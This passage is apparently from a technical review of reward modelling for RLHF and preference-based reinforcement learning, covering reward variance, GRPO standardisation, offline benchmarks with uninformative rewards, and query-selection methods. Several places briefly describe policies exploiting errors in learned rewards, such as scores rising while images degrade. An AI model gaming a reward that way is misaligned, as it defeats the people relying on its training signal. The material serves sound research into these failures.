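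To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the true reward and trained five others on its labels. The five differed in how many of their training prompts were paired with responses from the policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The other prompts were paired with responses from a public dataset. A sixth reward model ranked responses in the same order as the true reward but with smaller gaps between their scores. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale.

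| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 66% | 73% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 62% | 75% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

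The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, because the policy began to exploit errors in those rewards.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the compressed reward, which was built to have high accuracy but low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is usually harmful. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses also rose together among the five learned models, so the compressed reward is better evidence of their separate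 effects.

High variance isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models, and which one worked best depended on the policy. The least accurate model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward.

Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, warned that developers wrongly assume a reward model's test results, the score during training and the quality of the final policy will improve together. The assumption is safer for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy test strongly predicted best-of-N results, but results after reinforcement learning also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came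 from the same model family. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, but two quickly made the policy worse in reinforcement learning.

The learning signal also depends on which responses the reward gaps separate. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that can give an excellent response with reward 1, a mediocre one with reward 0.8, or many bad ones with reward −1. Suppose it gives the excellent response 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time. In a simple policy, a response's logit grows in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The average reward here is −0.82, so the mediocre response's logit grows 89 times as fast as the excellent one's, and the policy may settle on the mediocre response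 for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 would lead the policy directly to the excellent one.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that ignore harmless errors, and tested them with 13 reward models and four language models. The new measures usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. No single measure yet reliably predicts which reward model will train a given policy well.

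### Rescaling the rewards

In the two-action example, multiplying the rewards by 100 turns a gap of 0.01 into a gap of 1 and solves the problem. In practice it often changes little, because the usual optimiser, Adam, already adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. It also shifts the balance of the objective just as dividing the KL penalty by 100 would, so the policy can drift further from its starting point.

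Multiplying every reward by the same number also doesn't change the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Razin and colleagues had already put their reward models on a common scale, so low variance meant that a model's rewards for the policy's responses covered little of that scale. In preliminary experiments, further scaling didn't change the pattern. They point out that training estimates the slope from a limited sample of responses, so scaling up a small slope also scales up the noise in the estimate.

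Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, standardises rewards. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and +1, as do rewards of 0 and 1, so the size of the gap no longer matters.

But standardising can't tell a small real difference from an error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a response's real quality plus independent noise. The share of the variance that reflects quality is then

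$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

Suppose the noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of 0.1. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt, noise makes up 1% of the variance in rewards. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.01 on another prompt, noise makes up 99%. Without dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, rewards on the second prompt would vary only a tenth as much as on the first, and the noise would do little damage. After the division, both prompts influence the policy equally.

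In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and a reward model learned from comparisons, removing the division by the standard deviation raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward was exactly 0 or 1. So standardising is useful when small gaps in reward are reliable, and there is little reason to think they are when the reward model was learned from few comparisons.

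Sampling more responses per prompt reduces some of the noise. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the minimum noise in GRPO's estimated slope is inversely proportional to both the reward variance and the number of responses. If the variance halves, keeping this minimum the same takes twice as many responses. More responses only reduce errors that average out, and a reward model often repeats the same error across responses.

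*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such errors in image generation. The reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images of the same prompt, and standardising magnified the small differences. Colours became oversaturated with one reward model and images became unnaturally dark with another, while the scores kept rising. Pref-GRPO instead compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. This reduced the problem, but the rewards now depend on the model that makes the comparisons. If that model ranks eight nearly identical images consistently, their win rates still run from 0 to 1.

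Another approach is to favour prompts with high reward variance. *MMR1* (2025) does this, and proves that the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This avoids magnifying tiny differences in reward, but the policy learns less about prompts where the reward model scores its responses nearly the same.

### Do few comparisons make rewards flat?

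Regularisation is one reason to expect that a reward model learned from few comparisons will sometimes rank two behaviours correctly but give them similar rewards. Suppose the model minimises the total loss over the labels plus a penalty of $\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the rewards it gives the two behaviours. The best-fitting gap is 0.22 with one label favouring the first behaviour, 1.2 with 10 labels that all favour it, and 2.8 with 100.

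Rescaling would restore the reward gaps if they all shrank by the same factor, but they shrink unevenly when some distinctions have many labels and others have few. Suppose a robot's reward model is trained on 100 labels that favour standing over falling and one that favours smooth steps over jerky ones. Standing then earns 2.8 more than falling, and a smooth walk earns 0.22 more than a jerky one. Once the robot has learned to stand, only the smaller gap can guide further learning. The reward model is still very accurate on the original clips, because most of them only require it to tell standing from falling.

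Averaging several reward models can also weaken the learning signal. If three models put the gap between two responses at 2.0, −1.8 and 0.1, the average is only 0.1. A single model may give the policy a strong signal, but the models disagree about which response is better. The small average is then accurate, because the labels don't settle the question, and scaling it up would push the policy strongly toward a guess. Razin and colleagues suggest that combining reward models could also help, since one may separate responses that another scores alike, but they did not test this.

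Few labels can also make the rewards steep instead of flat, because the scores keep growing during training when no label contradicts the others and regularisation is weak. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows this with three options, one of which people rarely compare with the others. The standard loss overfits the few labels for that option, which makes the learned reward steep but wrong, and the policy settles on an option whose true reward is 0. Whether the rewards are flat therefore depends on regularisation, averaging and which distinctions the labels cover, not only on the number of labels.

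The measurements support only parts of this account. Razin and colleagues found that variance fell from 0.630 to 0.314 when none of the labelled responses came from the policy. They changed the source of the labelled responses but not the number of labels, so this is evidence about coverage. *MetaRM* (2024) reports that a reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt tend to move closer together as training changes the policy. To counter this, it trains the reward model to spread out its scores on the new responses while still fitting the old comparisons, but without new labels, the larger gaps may favour worse responses.

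*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* varied the number of comparisons but measured accuracy. It cites an estimate that doubling one dataset raised accuracy by 1.1%, and found that larger datasets often did not improve results on a broader test. None of these studies both varied the number of labels and measured reward variance on the policy's own responses, so the link between few labels and low reward variance is inferred from how the loss works.

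In simulated robotics, one experiment comes close to changing the gaps alone. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced LiRE, replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\hat R(A)}{\hat R(A) + \hat R(B)}$$

where all rewards are positive. This has the same effect as raising $e$ to the power of the standard score. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the order stays the same while the gap between the best two grows most. The table shows success rates with 500 ordinary comparisons from a simulated teacher, averaged over six runs.

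| Task | Standard formula | New formula | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 10% | 37% | 88% |
| Close a box | 10% | 11% | 93% |
| Turn a dial | 50% | 77% | 75% |
| Pull a lever | 51% | 70% | 98% |

On three of the four tasks, policies were better when the reward gaps near the top were wider. The paper offers the wider gaps only as a likely explanation, and they may not be the only cause, because the formula also changes how the reward model learns. On box closing, the new formula made little difference on its own. Success rose to 52% when LiRE also collected the comparisons as ranked lists. This suggests that the standard comparisons had left the reward model with rewards in the wrong order as well as too close together.

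### Good results from uninformative rewards

LiRE's developers collected new datasets for these tests because a policy trained on the usual datasets can do well even with the wrong reward. This is a particular problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns only from a fixed dataset of past behaviour.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used offline benchmark. They replaced every reward in a dataset with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies as usual. Neither replacement contains any information about which behaviour is better. The table gives some of the policies' true returns, averaged over three runs.

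| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the first three datasets, a constant reward did about as well as the true one. With zero reward, the training algorithm in these runs imitates the dataset, which is enough if the dataset contains good behaviour. In the maze data, a ball travels to many places, so the algorithm can't learn from imitation which destination the person wants.

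Shin and colleagues calculated how much performance each dataset loses without a useful reward:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\text{true-reward result} - \text{best uninformative result}}{\text{true-reward result} - \text{worst uninformative result}}$$

The uninformative results include those of the random policy, and negative degradation counts as zero. Degradation was 87% for the small maze and 2.5% for HalfCheetah at medium skill. Only five of the 17 datasets reached the 20% threshold that Shin and colleagues set for testing reward learning.

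On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100%, a reward model trained on comparisons scored 176% on the HalfCheetah expert dataset, and a constant reward scored 106%. At least part of the reward model's result can therefore be achieved without any comparisons.

Imitation doesn't fully explain why agents trained with wrong rewards can do well. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. The rewards were the true ones, zeros, random numbers, or the true ones with their signs reversed. On some datasets for the one-legged robot, agents trained with wrong rewards did much better than agents that imitated the data, and a few beat agents trained with the true reward.

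The algorithm and the data together cause this. Offline algorithms typically treat unfamiliar situations as bad, because the dataset can't show what happens there, so the agent learns to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible. In the one-legged robot's data, a recording ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings show it hopping successfully. The agent therefore learns to stay upright, whatever rewards the recordings carry. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay in familiar situations a survival instinct.

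Wrong rewards worked much worse when the data contained many ways to survive. All the HalfCheetah recordings have the same length, so survival doesn't indicate speed. On a HalfCheetah dataset that mixed medium and expert behaviour, performance fell as the rewards became more wrong. More varied data can therefore make a good reward more important, even though it also helps a reward model learn.

Language models show a similar effect when trained with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on a newer test. One explanation is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8%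 for a Llama model. Another explanation is that the training algorithm strengthens habits the model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes the gains to abilities that the starting model has but doesn't reliably use. These experiments concern rewards for correct answers, but a learned reward model could get credit for the same kind of improvement.

### Testing whether the reward model helped

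The simplest test is to repeat the training with uninformative rewards, keeping the data, algorithm and amount of training the same. Li and colleagues recommend doing this on offline benchmarks, and propose a score for how much a dataset helps by itself:

$$\frac{\text{best achievable return}}{\text{best achievable return} - \text{worst return with wrong rewards}}$$

If the best return is 100, the score is 1.25 when the worst wrong reward gives a return of 20, and 5 when it gives 80. A high score means the dataset is a poor test of a reward model.

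Shin and colleagues' small maze experiment is an example of a convincing result. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained with the true reward scores 100, a policy trained with a constant reward scored about 13. A policy trained with a reward model learned from 10 to 15 simulated comparisons scored 93.5. Both policies were trained on the same dataset, so nearly all of the difference must come from the reward.

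A stricter control would be a reward model trained on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels. Its rewards would vary between behaviours, as rewards learned from real labels do, but would carry no information about people's preferences. This control would show whether the human labels helped or whether any varying reward would have worked as well.

Another good test is to teach opposite behaviours from the same data. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random attempts to control a pole attached to a moving cart, then used comparisons to teach one policy to spin the pole clockwise and another counter-clockwise. In the random data, the pole spun in each direction, with the cart in view, for about 72 of every 200 steps. The trained policies reached 128 steps clockwise and 190 counter-clockwise. Neither imitation nor a constant reward could produce both results, because each would be the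 same for the two tasks.

For language models, the equivalent controls are to train with random rewards, start from models in several families, and test on questions written after those models finished training. Developers can also measure the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its rewards on the policy's own responses, before and during reinforcement learning. If the policy doesn't improve, these measurements help developers tell whether the reward model ranks the responses wrongly or gives them nearly equal rewards.

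## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

A thousand clips can form 499,500 pairs, but most projects can collect only a few hundred or a few thousand answers. Many of the pairs would waste a person's time, because the reward model can already predict the answer or nobody could tell the two clips apart. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pick the most useful pairs. Some experiments show large gains from this, but it is difficult to do better than choosing pairs at random.

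### Scoring a question before asking it

Most methods keep several reward models that all fit the answers so far. Where their predictions differ, the answers have left something undetermined. Suppose there are $M$ models, model $m$ predicts that clip A wins with probability $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. Three scores are common:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

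$$\text{entropy} = H(\bar p) = -\bar p \log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when the average prediction is 50% and 0 when that prediction is certain. Information gain subtracts from this entropy the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which model was right, because the person might still be unsure which clip is better. Some versions of the disagreement measure use each model's predicted winner (1 or 0) instead of its probability.

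*Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, gives the example of a robot learning how fast to move when it picks up plates. If the right speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, comparing 4.9 with 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but nobody could see the difference. For example, suppose the robot has two equally plausible reward models, one that adds 0.5 for every extra metre per second and one that subtracts 0.5.

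| | 4.9 or 5.1 m/s? | 2 or 8 m/s? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the faster clip, model 1 | 52% | 95% |
| Chance of choosing the faster clip, model 2 | 48% | 5% |
| Disagreement about the winner | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Disagreement about the probability | 0.0006 | 0.20 |
| Entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.002 bits | 0.72 bits |

If the person chooses the faster clip, the probability that model 1 is right rises from 50% to 52% with the first question and from 50% to 95% with the second. The second question is clearly better, even though both have the same entropy and the same disagreement about the winner.

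Bıyık and colleagues prove that an older rule, volume removal, gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical clips. The rule worked in practice only because the search for a good pair usually stopped before finding such a pair. For questions with two options, the volume-removal score is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which ranks pairs in the same order as entropy, so entropy also gives identical clips the highest possible score.

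This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' result that pairs of similar quality measure reward gaps most precisely, because two clips can have similar rewards and still look very different, such as a fast, jerky movement and a slow, smooth one. A choice between those shows how the person weighs speed against smoothness, whereas a choice between two nearly identical clips shows very little.

Information gain can also determine when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when no remaining question has a gain larger than its penalty. If the penalty is 0.1 bits for every question, the robot should ask someone to compare 2 and 8 metres per second but not 4.9 and 5.1. Setting the penalty is harder, because it requires deciding how many bits a few seconds of someone's time are worth.

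One study compared choosing questions by information gain with choosing them by volume removal, both in simulations and with people, who also watched a real robot arm. People found the information-gain questions easier, and the robot learned faster from them. The rewards in this study were weighted sums of a few chosen features, so it was easy to keep track of every plausible reward, which is much harder when the reward is a neural network.

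### Estimating a neural network's uncertainty

With neural networks, researchers usually train several reward models separately, which multiplies the computation required and produces only a handful of models. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) propose PreferenceEKF, which requires less computation. It adapts the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking quantities such as a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. PreferenceEKF uses the filter to track a reward model's parameters, treating each human answer as a noisy measurement.

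A small reward network has several thousand parameters, too many to track in this way. PreferenceEKF therefore lets them vary in only 200 directions:

$$\theta = \theta_* + A z$$

Here $\theta_*$ is a starting point, $z$ is a list of 200 numbers and $A$ converts them into changes to the full network. In the standard version, a short training run on eight labelled pairs supplies both the starting point and the directions. The filter keeps a best guess for $z$ and an estimate of how uncertain that guess is. After each answer, it updates the guess:

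$$z \leftarrow z + K\,(y - \hat p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise, $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of choosing A, and $K$ is larger when the filter is less certain. An expected answer therefore changes little, and a surprising one changes more. The filter doesn't have to go through earlier answers again. To score the next questions, PreferenceEKF draws 100 values of $z$, turns each into a reward model and calculates the information gain.

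Zhou and Biyik tested this with 60 further comparisons per task on 12 simulated tasks, with 5–15% of the labels wrong. PreferenceEKF ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five models and predicted held-out answers better. The policies trained on the learned rewards were about equally good with either method of choosing questions. This is weak evidence about whether the method affects policy quality, because the tasks come from D4RL, where Shin and colleagues found that even a constant reward can produce a good policy.

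### Asking about behaviour the policy will use

All these scores measure what an answer would add to the reward model, not how much it would help the policy. Suppose a robot has learned to walk, but its reward models still disagree about whether falling forwards is worse than falling backwards. A comparison of the two falls might get the highest score, yet the answer would hardly affect a robot that no longer falls. Researchers call this mismatch query–policy misalignment.

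The problem is likely when queries come from a store of all past behaviour. If the store holds a million steps and the current policy produced the last 50,000, only 5% of randomly drawn clips show what the policy does now. Among 100 random pairs, about 10 would contain at least one such clip, and probably none would contain two.

A simple remedy is to draw queries from the policy's most recent trajectories, so that the comparisons are on-policy. But recent clips tend to look alike, which makes them harder to compare. Older answers are still worth keeping in the training data, as Wolf and colleagues found with language models.

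Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods for choosing queries have neglected how much behaviour the whole set of comparisons covers. They show that reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons are reliable on trajectories like those in the set but make mistakes on unfamiliar ones the policy reaches by exploring. Mistakes about behaviour close to the current policy's do the most damage. Suppose people have compared clips of a robot walking at up to 1 metre per second, and it now walks at the top of that range. An error in the reward for walking at 1.2 metres per second can mislead the next update, while an error at 5 metres per second may not matter for a long time.

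Their method, Proximal Policy Exploration (PPE), has two parts:

- **Proximal-policy extension** makes the agent explore behaviour that is close to its current policy but rare in the comparisons. In the example, the robot would deliberately try walking slightly faster than 1 metre per second.
- **Mixture distribution query** then selects both familiar and unfamiliar behaviour for people to compare. The unfamiliar clips extend the range in which the reward model is reliable, and the familiar ones keep it accurate where it already works.

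In Zhu and colleagues' tests on a range of continuous-control tasks, PPE used human labels and the agent's experience more efficiently than the other methods tested.

RUNE, an earlier method, also encourages exploration but doesn't restrict it to behaviour near the current policy. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models and add a bonus where they disagree:

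$$r_{\text{total}} = \text{mean of the three rewards} + \beta_t \times \text{their standard deviation}$$

The weight $\beta_t$ shrinks during training, so the agent tries uncertain behaviour early on, and people can then compare clips of it. Suppose the models give one action rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and all give another action 0.6. The first action has a lower mean (0.5) but a standard deviation of 0.24. Its total, the mean plus $\beta_t$ times the standard deviation, is higher as long as $\beta_t$ is above about 0.4. Once $\beta_t$ falls below that, the second action has the higher total.

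Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE and tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks with a perfect simulated teacher. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
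| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |

The gains are consistent but uncertain, because results varied widely between runs. On the door-unlocking task, both methods had a standard deviation of at least 40 percentage points.

RUNE depends on the reward models disagreeing wherever they might be wrong. But all three learn from the same comparisons, so they can make the same mistake. If every model has learned that longer answers are always better, they may give a 1,200-word answer similar scores, and the bonus will be small where a correction would help most. Choosing queries by disagreement has the same weakness.

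### Planning and fixed datasets

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, let the agent look for informative behaviour before it acts. Their method learns to predict the results of actions, imagines many possible plans and scores each one:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t + \lambda_r u^r_t + \lambda_d u^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\hat V + \lambda_q u^q\big)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $\hat V$ is the predicted total reward after the plan ends at step $H$. The $u$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the results of actions and the total reward after the plan ends. The $\lambda$ terms set how much each kind of uncertainty counts, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps. The agent takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. Once the label budget runs out, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

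Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 to 10,000 simulated labels per task. The success rates below are averages over all of training, so they depend on how fast a method learns as well as how well it performs at the end.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| UBP2 without the bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| UBP2 without its rule for choosing pairs | 69.3% |
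| The same planner with neither bonuses nor the rule | 62.6% |
| RUNE | 60.8% |

The rule for choosing pairs made much more difference than the bonus for reward uncertainty, but it isn't clear why it works. It scores each pair by taking the reward models' predicted probabilities that one particular clip wins, and adding their average to their standard deviation. With two reward models, the score is the higher of the two predictions. A pair for which both models predict 99% scores 0.99, while a pair for which they predict 95% and 5% scores 0.95. The rule can therefore select a question whose answer is almost certain over one that would settle a disagreement between the models. Even so, it beat choosing pairs by disagreement or by entropy on the harder tasks. Perhaps clips that clearly win show more of the good behaviour the robot needs to learn.

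Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, address the offline case, where people can only compare trajectories from a fixed dataset. They point out that choosing by disagreement or information gain can spend labels on behaviour that has nothing to do with the best policy. OPRIDE therefore trains a value function for each reward model, which estimates the total reward that can follow from a state. It then selects the two trajectories with the largest

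$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the value functions. Suppose $V_i$ gives two trajectories values of 10 and 4, and $V_j$ gives them 3 and 9. The score is $|7 - (-5)| = 12$, because the functions disagree strongly about which trajectory is better. If the values are instead 10 and 9 from $V_i$, and 3 and 2 from $V_j$, the score is 0. The functions still differ by 7 on each trajectory, but both put the first one ahead by 1, so asking a person wouldn't show which function is right.

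OPRIDE updates its reward models and value functions after every answer, so the labeller may have to wait between questions. When it trains the final policy, it also gives future rewards less weight wherever the value functions disagree.

With only 10 comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks. The next best method averaged 57.0, and a method that chose queries by disagreement averaged 30.4. OPRIDE's lead was smaller on maze tasks, where it averaged 56.8 and the next best method averaged 52.8.

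Yang and colleagues also trained policies with uninformative and reversed rewards. On a sweeping task, a policy trained with zero reward everywhere scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5, so the comparisons helped. On a pushing task, zero reward scored 57.5 and OPRIDE 59.1, while the other methods that learned from comparisons scored between 1.8 and 30.7. OPRIDE's large lead over those methods is therefore weak evidence that it asked better questions, since a policy could do nearly as well without any comparisons.

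### Getting more from each question

Instead of choosing better pairs, developers can ask for more than one choice at a time. One option is to have people rank several clips. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to rankings by treating them as a series of choices, first the best clip, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\hat R_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat R_j}}$$

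If three clips have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73. This full ranking therefore has probability 0.49.

A ranking of five clips implies ten pairwise comparisons but contains less information than ten separate answers can. There are 120 possible orders, so a ranking gives at most $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits. Sorting five clips also takes up to seven comparisons, so the labeller makes about one judgment for each bit of information. Ranking mostly saves viewing time, because the labeller watches five clips instead of the 20 in ten separate pairs.

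In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used rankings of three, four or five images to train simulated robot arms, with a success rate of 86% in the best case. In each of three tasks, at least one ranking length performed about as well as the pairwise methods or better, but picking the best of three lengths afterwards makes rankings look somewhat better than they are. The labeller was GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can compare many images without tiring, so the result doesn't show that rankings save human effort. Katkuri and colleagues note that people may struggle to rank several clips that differ only slightly.

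People can also give reasons for their choices, which could help the reward model find the features that matter. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared 350 pairs of routes for a simulated off-road robot and tagged the better route with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the tags:

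$$L = L_{\text{choice}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reasons}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{regularisation}}$$

Both predictions use the same internal features, so the tags can influence the reward. When Nayak and colleagues added the learned reward to the ordinary task reward, the success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. The human feedback helped, but this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasons.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people decide what to compare. Suppose a robot is putting toast on a plate. In one clip it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In the other it uses a spatula but drops the toast. It's hard to say which clip is better overall, but easy to say which is better for hygiene and which for completing the task. People named such criteria in their own words and compared the clips on each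 one separately. The policy then learned from all the resulting scores without merging them into one.

For the toast task, people gave more than 1,477 answers about 295 pairs, on 41 differently worded criteria. Collecting these answers was about 50% faster per answer than collecting ordinary comparisons, because people watched each pair only once. If each answer took half as long, a pair with five answers still took about two and a half times as long as an ordinary comparison, so the method saves time only if the extra answers are useful.

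They do seem to be useful. On four tasks with a real robot arm, the method's average success rate was 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's. In simulation, Torne and colleagues also gave the single-question method as many comparisons as the new method had answers. This nearly closed the gap on an object-rearranging task, where the single-question method succeeded 79% of the time and the new method 84%. The gap remained large on a task that required placing a nut quickly on the right-hand peg. The recordings showed fast placements only on the left, and separate scores for speed and position helped the policy learn to place the nut quickly on the right.

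### Chosen or random questions, and real people

Christiano and colleagues found that choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random in some tasks. More recent results are also mixed. Zhou and Biyik tested five methods for estimating uncertainty, each with questions chosen at random and with questions chosen by information gain. The table shows how much choosing by information gain, rather than at random, improved a score for how quickly the reward model learned to predict held-out answers.

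| Method | Gain from choosing | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five models | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the network's last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions helped the ensemble most and made no clear difference to PreferenceEKF. With chosen questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Even with random questions, it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with chosen ones. In this comparison, how the reward model learned from the answers mattered more than which questions people answered. When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by disagreement or entropy instead, PreferenceEKF again did no better than with random ones.

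Yang and colleagues' results suggest the scoring rule matters. They compared ways of choosing 10 questions on seven robot-arm tasks, keeping the rest of OPRIDE the same. The average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement, and 83 with questions chosen by OPRIDE's rule. About two-thirds of OPRIDE's gain over random questions came from just two tasks, sweeping and inserting a peg.

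It's less clear whether the gains hold when people answer the questions. The tests of RUNE and UBP2 used perfect simulated teachers, which would answer the question about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second correctly every time. People would often get it wrong, so these tests miss a major drawback of asking hard questions. In Bıyık and colleagues' study, easier questions did help when people answered them, but the study compared them with questions chosen by volume removal, not at random.

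Zhou and Biyik also repeated their experiment with labels from many different people. None of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the labellers wanted different things. Their scoring rule treats all the answers as coming from one person, so it can keep selecting pairs on which people disagree, even though more answers won't settle the disagreement.

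Developers can check whether choosing pairs helps in their own setting by spending part of the budget on random pairs and training a second reward model on those alone. They also need some random pairs for testing. Chosen pairs are usually the hardest for the reward model to predict, so its accuracy on them is a poor measure of its accuracy on ordinary behaviour.

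## Adding information beyond the human labels

Even well-chosen questions leave most behaviour without a label. Researchers fill the gaps from other sources, including the reward model's own predictions, unlabelled recordings, earlier tasks, public votes, other AI models and hand-written rewards. Each source replaces human answers with an assumption about what people want, and the reward model learns the wrong thing where the assumption is false.

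### Letting the reward model label pairs

A pseudo-label is a model's answer to a comparison, used in training as if a person had given it. SURF, one of PEBBLE's successors, takes unlabelled pairs of clips from the agent's experience and uses the reward model to predict which clip is better. It keeps a prediction only if its predicted probability is above a high threshold, such as 99%. The reward model then trains on both the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels. SURF also cuts shorter clips out of the labelled ones and gives them the same labels, which assumes that a preference for a whole clip holds for most of it.

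A pseudo-label adds no information about what the person wants, because the reward model produces it using only what it learned from the person's answers. The unlabelled pairs only add examples of behaviour. Suppose a person has labelled ten pairs of clips in which a robot either grasps a cup or misses it. If the reward model recognises a grasp in a thousand other clips, training on those clips can teach it that the cup's position on the table doesn't matter.

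A higher confidence threshold excludes more wrong pseudo-labels, but those it keeps change the reward model less. If the reward model gives the winner a probability of $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap has size $1-p$. A pseudo-label with 99% confidence therefore has a slope of only 0.01 and changes the reward model very little. One with 60% confidence has a slope of 0.4, but is wrong 40% of the time even if the model's probabilities are accurate.

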